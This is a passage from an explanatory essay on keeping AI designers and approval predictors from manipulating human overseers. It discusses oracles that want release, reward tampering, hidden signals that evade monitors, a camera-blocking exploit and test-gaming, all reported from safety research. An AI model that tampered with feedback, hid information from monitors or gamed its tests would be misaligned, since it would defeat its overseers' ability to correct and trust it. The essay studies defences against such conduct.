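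A city that fears rare quirks could choose at random from a larger group of high-scoring networks. In the example with the 10-point quirk, choosing at random from the 540 highest-scoring of two thousand networks gives an average quality of 1.2, which is better than taking the top one. If the errors were normally distributed, choosing at random would lose most of the benefit of screening. The better method depends on the distribution of the errors, which the city can only estimate by having people examine some of the highest-scoring networks very carefully.

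### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how real reward models fail under selection. Human judgements were too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers with the small models, and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-n selection, they found that true quality follows

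R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how strongly selection changes the answers. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. The curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at 1 with about 150 candidates, then fall to 0.92 with 2,000 and 0.66 with 60,000.

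Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, the reward model might have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true at some length. Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

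The experiment leaves out the gap between what people approve of and what they want, because it treated the large reward model's score as the truth. It also leaves out generators that deliberately exploit the reward model, because the models of 2022 weren't capable of it. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula may fail for models that are capable of it. They also mention that different reward models are substantially correlated, which is a problem for Drexler's plan to use several critics, since adding critics with the same blind spot helps little.

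The decline also occurs without a separate predictor. Developers can train a model directly on people's preferences without fitting a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also describes this case. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

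More recent work connects the safe amount of selection to the number of human judgements behind the predictor. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developers allow. If K is too small relative to log M, the developers waste some of the information in the comparisons, and if it is too large, they select on noise.

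Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers per question. The predicted dependence on M fitted the results very well. Much more data improved quality only a little. In the bare formula, 500 times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 40%. They used the true scores to find the best number of candidates for each predictor. A city doesn't have those scores, so it would need a rule for when to stop adding candidates.

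Their theory gives a rough limit. The gain is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible designs that are relevant to the present task. If the board has compared 300 pairs of networks (M = 300) and p is a tenth, log(1 + 2pM) is 4.1. Taking the best of 165 candidates uses a K of 4.1, and taking the best of two thousand uses 6.6, so 300 comparisons can't justify picking a single winner from a night's output. Passing on the top ten instead lowers K to about 5.3, which is still too high. The real limit may be less strict, because a predictor that starts from a language model already contains some information about what people like. But if the board generates more candidates without casting more votes, it should expect the extra ones to add mostly error.

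### Answers of a few bits

If the screening service is itself a capable system that nobody fully trusts, limiting it to verdicts protects people as well as the generator. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, analyse this idea for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They assume, pessimistically, that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it wants to be released, and that some message would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its users already believe to be safe. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either answer could persuade anyone to release the oracle.

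The protection requires an oracle that maximizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that maximizes long-run reward could give a series of answers that are each harmless but do harm in combination. Using several oracles brings back this danger. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Together the oracles can send any 10-bit message, including a dangerous one. Splitting the answer this way is safe only if people can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

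A screening service that gives two thousand verdicts a night is in the same position. Each verdict is harmless, but together they determine what the board reads, and a service with its own aims could keep every network with a cheap tunnel from the board for months. Clearing the service's memory and using several critics, as Drexler does, both make this much harder. The random sample of rejected networks would give the board a chance to notice.

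The generator is harder to restrict in this way because a transit network takes millions of bits to describe. The city could have people draw up ten networks and ask the generator only which is best, which would limit its answer to 3.3 bits. But people would then be designing the networks, which is most of what the generator was for.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against questions where giving an answer helps to make it true, such as which share price will rise. A prediction of approval can have this effect, because some board members who read that a network has a 94% chance of approval may take that as a recommendation. The board should therefore vote before it sees any prediction.

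They also suggest testing whether an oracle is good at choosing research projects by funding its choice along with a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two. The city's engineers could likewise mix a few random networks in with the ten that passed, without telling the board which are which. If the board likes the random ones just as much, the service is useless. This test measures how well the service predicts approval, not whether the approved networks are any good.

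### Theft and misuse of the predictor

Isolation puts the most dangerous knowledge in one system, which makes it easier to guard but more rewarding to steal. A tunnelling company that wants the contract could use a stolen copy to test fifty versions of its proposal against each member of the board. The service's query limits wouldn't apply to the copy, and its overseers wouldn't see the log. In the experiments on political opinions, using a predictor to select responses made small chatbots considerably more persuasive, even though that predictor knew nothing about particular officials.

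Anyone who can submit enough proposals and see the results can train an imitation of the predictor without stealing its files. Exact scores make this much faster than verdicts do. The measures that slow the generator's learning also slow this kind of theft.

The city's own staff could misuse the service without stealing anything. A mayor who favours one route could run several versions of the plan through the service and bring the board the one it was least likely to question. Drexler acknowledges that bad actors could use approval models, but replies that strong AI is coming anyway and may be needed for effective countermeasures. That may be true for the world as a whole, but it does little to reassure a transport board.

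The predictor would be safer if it contained less information worth stealing. If the engineers train it only on votes that the board cast after studying full timetables and forecasts, it will learn more about what the members want and less about how a summary misleads them. This also reduces the error that selection can exploit. But each vote will take more of the board's time, so there will be fewer votes, and the service will have to select from fewer candidates.

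### Two walls

The design needs one wall between the generator and the screening service, and another between both of them and a final check. The two walls protect different things, as the example of the two thousand networks shows.

A perfect approval predictor passes exactly the 540 networks that the board likes. If the board then reads them, it approves every one, and the share that are good stays at one third. The generator still has no model of humans, but the board's review is worthless as an audit because the service has already selected for everything the board would miss. The board's review adds less as the service gets better at predicting it.

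Now suppose a separate team goes through the full timetables of the networks that pass. It catches 80% of the bad ones, wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the board's. The share of good networks depends on what the generator has learned:

| What the generator has learned | Good networks after the service | Good networks after the separate team |
|---|---|---|
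| Nothing about the board or the team | 33% | 69% |
| The board's habits, so that 80% of bad networks look good to it | 11% | 36% |
| The board's habits, and enough about the team that it catches only 20% of bad networks | 11% | 12% |

The first two rows differ because of the generator's isolation. To maintain that isolation, the city has to use separate models, keep scores and verdicts away from the generator, leave accepted designs out of its training data and limit the number of rebuilds. Even then, isolation only prevents the generator from learning more about people. A generator trained on human text may already have learned enough to put it partway to the second row.

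The wall around the separate team keeps the city out of the last row. Neither the generator nor the service may train on the team's findings. The engineers should learn only whether a design failed, and after a few failures the city should appoint a new team with different methods. The engineers will take longer to fix a network if they don't know why it failed. But if the city can build only one wall, it should build this one, because it works even when the generator knows people well.

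## Removing the incentive to manipulate instead of the knowledge

Neither wall removes the information about people that a generator learned from human text. Several designs leave that information in place and change what training rewards, so that the system gets no extra reward for influencing the people who judge its work.

### Advice scored as if the client had followed it

If developers optimise advice for its results, they also optimise it for acceptance, because advice that nobody follows has no results. Drexler expects an adviser trained this way to at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to get fallible clients to follow its plan. His alternative is to optimise advice for the result it would have if the client followed it.

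Suppose an adviser can recommend trams, worth 100 to the city, or buses, worth 70. It can describe either option accurately or flatteringly.

| Advice | Chance that the board accepts | Score for the result | Score for the result if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams, accurate summary | 40% | 40 | 100 |
| Trams, flattering summary | 80% | 80 | 100 |
| Buses, accurate summary | 90% | 63 | 70 |
| Buses, flattering summary | 95% | 66.5 | 70 |

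Training on the result favours the flattering summary of the trams. Training on the result that would follow if the advice were accepted also favours trams, but the wording doesn't affect the score. This training therefore doesn't discourage a flattering style that the adviser has already picked up from human text.

Drexler argues that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how likely the action is. This holds if the wording of a summary changes only how often the board accepts, but wording can also change the conditions under which it accepts. Suppose the trams are worth 160 if the local economy grows and 40 if it shrinks, with equal chances. If the board is as likely to accept an ordinary summary in either case, the accepted plans average 100. If it accepts an alarming summary only when growth is coming, the accepted plans average 160, for the same trams. Developers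 who average over accepted advice would therefore reward the alarming summary. They need to estimate the result as if the board had accepted in both cases. That requires a simulation, because nobody can observe trams that the city didn't build.

The measure of the result also matters, because an adviser judged by the board's own satisfaction ten years later can still gain by making the board easier to satisfy. Drexler would have advisers offer several options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk, so that nobody has to reduce the client's wishes to one number. He accepts that avoiding options that meet the stated goal in a perverse way still depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

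He also warns that competition can restore the incentive to manipulate. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' advice, the most popular systems may be the most seductive, just as the news stories that get the most attention are often false. A city could hire ten advisers, all trained on what would result if their advice were accepted, and renew the contract of the one whose advice the board accepted most often. Acceptance would then decide which adviser the city kept, even though no adviser's training rewarded it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed a similar test when users in a trial seemed to like it.

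### Forecasts that nobody reads

An approval predictor's forecasts can sway a vote even though it doesn't recommend anything. Suppose the board is evenly divided over a network and follows confident forecasts, so that a published forecast of 95% leads to approval 95% of the time and a forecast of 5% leads to approval 5% of the time. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the vote, counting approval as 1 and rejection as 0. The average penalty is then 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, but 0.0475 for either confident forecast. Training on these votes would teach the predictor to make confident forecasts that decide close votes.

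Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* to avoid this. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated process waits for the real outcome and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward, and the system shuts it down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

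where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the answer and F is the outcome. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the average score is highest when the forecast equals the expected outcome. The best answer is therefore the outcome to expect if nobody reads the answer. A persuasive answer earns nothing extra, because the reward is always zero when there is anyone to persuade.

They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, publishing a forecast of 6 for a company that would have made 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned only from erasures. Its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, since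 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Ordinary training on published forecasts could have taught the network to make that forecast.

Sometimes people want a forecast to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where the most useful predictions are the ones that people prevent from coming true. If the screening service predicts that residents will reject a network because of a noisy depot, and the engineers then move the depot, ordinary scoring counts the helpful warning as an error. Scoring only the hidden forecasts avoids this problem.

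A city could apply this to votes with fairly little effort. Having the board vote before it sees any forecast removes most of the incentive to manipulate, but the board still knows that a network on its desk has probably passed the screen. The engineers should therefore score the service only on networks that were sent to the board at random, mixed in with the others. If the board reads thirty networks a night and 5% of them arrive this way, the service learns from one or two votes a night, which is very slow.

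Other questions are much harder to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. To train an oracle on how well networks serve residents after ten years, the city would have to build some networks without reading the oracle's advice about them. The automated scoring must also be safe from manipulation. And after an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, because the first oracle would then do best by predicting a world the second one had influenced.

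*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads it. The version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to withhold real answers, but the answers can only be as good as that model.

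None of this makes the board a better judge, so a service that passes the networks with the highest forecasts still selects for defects the board overlooks.

### Approval of an action that the system did not take

A system that acts in the world while it learns from approval can interfere with that approval. It might press a button that raises its score, or gradually change its user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a defence. The system uses its current policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to choose two actions independently. It carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval.

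Suppose useful work deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next score. Ordinary training gives work 1 and tampering 5, so the system learns to tamper. Now suppose the system is trained with decoupled approval and currently carries out each action half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 2.5 points to the score of whichever action the system asks about. Work averages 3.5 and tampering 2.5, so work leads by the correct margin of 1.

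Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples for points. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty when a detector reports tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
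| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True points, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6% in the last row is presumably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. With another learning algorithm, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%. Each figure is an average of two training runs. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human approval.

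The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without it. But the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did much better with an evaluator that did not check for tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. They worry about *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise approval specifically for themselves. Suppose an AI that runs the trains can also send messages to the residents who rate it. Decoupling cancels the effect of a cheerful message that makes residents rate everything higher, but not of one that convinces them night trains are a waste of money, because that raises their approval of cutting night trains in particular.

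The method offers little for a generator that only submits designs, because the board has to read a proposal to score it, and that same text might mislead the board.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

Decoupled approval is a special case of a more general method. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start by identifying *delicate* parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what would be good and deliberate influence can easily do harm. Developers don't have to write a reward that specifies which beliefs people should have if they can train a system that gains nothing by changing those beliefs.

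The method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. In the transit example, arrows run from the generator's action to the network's service and to the board members' standards, and from both of these to approval, which is the reward. A generator can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. The city wants to keep the chain through service, so developers break the one through the members' standards by removing the arrow from the action to those standards. Over several steps, they also have to break indirect chains from the action to the standards, such as those through earlier changes in service.

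They remove these arrows only when calculating the reward. If a is the action and Z is the delicate part, ordinary training calculates the reward from a and the Z that a causes. A *path-specific objective* calculates it from a and the Z that a default action would have caused. Suppose better timetables would raise the chance of approval from 50% to 60%, while a campaign that persuaded members not to care about night trains would raise it to 75%. If developers calculate the reward using the standards members would have had without the campaign, the campaign scores 50%, below the timetables' 60%.

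In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent whose calculation holds the person's position fixed gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

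A second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles. Users who got good recommendations returned more often, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that it is unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise someone can still do so if the articles that interest them most are also radicalising.

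The transit board isn't stable in this sense. A generator that minimises average waiting times may drop the night trains, and the resulting average will make the network look better than it is, even though training never rewarded changing the board's views.

Deciding which of the board's beliefs to protect is also hard. If the city treats the members' beliefs about a particular network as delicate, the generator gets no credit for an honest summary that corrects a misunderstanding. If it protects only their general standards, the generator still gains by misleading them about that network. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this a complicated ethical decision. They add that when actions have consequences over several steps, experiments generally can't identify the effect along one path, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. To remove the incentive with a simulation, the city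 would have to simulate what the board would have thought, and that simulation is itself a human model.

### Planning no further than the overseer can follow

In the apple experiment, tampering fell from 78% to 18% before any decoupling. Uesato and colleagues credit this to *myopic* optimisation, which trains each action only on its own approval, not later rewards. An agent trained this way tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them.

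*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, with Rohin Shah as senior author) developed this into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps, so it can reward an early step for setting up a later trick. MONA trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, which the overseer makes without seeing what the step led to. The system therefore has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later ones.

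Suppose a generator proposes on Monday that every summary open with the average waiting time, and on Tuesday designs networks that look good in that format. Ordinary training would reward Monday's proposal for Tuesday's approvals. Under MONA, Monday's proposal earns a high reward only if the overseer thinks the format is useful.

In a similar experiment from the paper, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It earned rewards for writing valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write a program that passed. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on tests the researchers had held back. The rewards for each step were the same in both cases.

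In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers biased the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely detected this. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

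In one run, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality. The model with ordinary training still hid the nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which suggests that a model's earlier tendencies can matter as much as the new reward.

In their third experiment, an agent had to push one block into a hole on a small grid while a camera watched. The agent could score twice if it first blocked the camera with one block. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the released data, that ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA, the agent never cheated this way and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

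That overseer had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with classifiers that had learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating, which is closer to what an approval predictor could provide. The best version didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely achieves anything is unlikely to manage a two-stage trick.

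The source of the approval can determine whether the model cheats. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, and used that decision as approval for the rewritten application. The model learned to cheat again by hinting at nationality to the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues also consider using a prediction market as the overseer. Traders might notice the hidden hint and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone that the reward was undeserved.

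An approval predictor that forecasts the board's final vote would have the same fault. If it predicts that opening with the average waiting time will lead to approvals later, it will score Monday's format highly because the trick works. The overseer in MONA has to judge whether a step makes sense rather than forecast whether it will succeed with the board.

Even with a good overseer, the system still has an incentive to mislead within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't solve sycophancy and that the system still gains by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They recommend making each step no bigger than people can evaluate accurately. A complete transit network with its summary is far too big, so the city would have to approve routes, stations and timetables separately. MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody understands in advance, such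 as AlphaGo's famous move that baffled expert players. Its developers didn't recommend it for the systems that existed in January 2025.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would avoid training on approval. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts what people and other agents will do without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training models to please people amounts to training them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs.

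*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Before training, another process separates facts from claims. It would turn a sentence from the board's minutes, "The network serves everyone at night", into a record that the minutes contain this sentence. The Predictor would then have to estimate separately, from all the evidence, how likely it is that the network does serve everyone at night.

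This is an attempt to avoid the human simulator. A city could ask how likely the board is to approve a network and how likely the network is to leave nurses stranded. If the answers were 90% and 97%, the engineers would know that the board was about to overlook something. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favour facts as explanations for what people write, even in subjects where few facts can be checked. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test this assumption and that the model might hold beliefs it can't express in language. The SmartVault problem is therefore only partly solved.

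Their central requirement is *consequence invariance*. Developers may not reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of publishing a forecast. In the divided board case, any one of the forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would prove accurate if published, and separate code would choose among them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

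The same kind of code uses the Predictor as a guardrail. Before it releases an answer or allows another AI system to act, it queries the Predictor for the probability of specified harms and blocks the answer or action if that probability is above a threshold. For a transit network, the query might cover flooded cellars or stranded passengers, but it wouldn't include the board's opinion of the network.

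Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that would cause serious harm from behind its guardrail:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They support both claims with arguments rather than measurements, and a convincing value for either number would be more useful than the inequality.

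LawZero published the paper in July 2026, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions. The experiments on LawZero's research page address a different question. They showed that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers have disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, dropout, is also a common training technique, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction in November 2026.

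The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, questions designed to fool the Predictor, or deliberate misuse, and a screening service would face all of these. Suppose the guardrail mistakenly clears 1% of harmful designs, and its errors are independent. If a generator submits 300 harmful designs, there is about a 95% chance that at least one gets through. The generator's search can find the Predictor's scattered errors even if the Predictor has no hidden plan. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

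The Predictor can be misused because it contains a good model of people. According to the 2025 proposal, somebody could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. Its honest answers about the board would also help a tunnelling company as much as a stolen approval predictor would.

### Whether overseers must see the difference

Christiano wanted safety methods that work even if an AI has a good model of humans. Designs that remove the incentive to manipulate have this advantage over designs that withhold knowledge, because they don't fail as soon as the system works out a hidden fact. But if an incentive remains, knowledge makes it more dangerous. For example, a MONA generator that has learned what the board overlooks can write a more misleading summary in a single step.

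Garrabrant doubted that overseers could distinguish a system that models people honestly from one that models them to manipulate them. These designs partly avoid the problem, because overseers don't need to recognise a kind of manipulation that the system never had a reason to learn. In the loan experiment, the monitor couldn't detect the hidden nationality, but MONA prevented the hints anyway because training didn't reward them.

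The overseers do need to know that the model hasn't learned to manipulate people elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, and that a model might still pursue such tricks because of a character its developers gave it. Bengio and colleagues suspect that models can pick up human drives by learning to imitate human text. If a city uses MONA to train such a model, the overseers may still want to check what it is doing when it thinks about the chairwoman's vote, which Garrabrant thought they would be unable to do.

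None of these experiments used human reviewers. Programs or other models supplied the approval, and the readers, investors and users were simulated. A more direct test would train two copies of the same language model, one on reviewers' approval and the other with one of these methods, and then show both copies' designs to people who don't know which copy made each one. If the researchers knew which designs were bad, they could compare how many of each copy's bad designs the reviewers accepted, as Wen and colleagues did with wrong answers.
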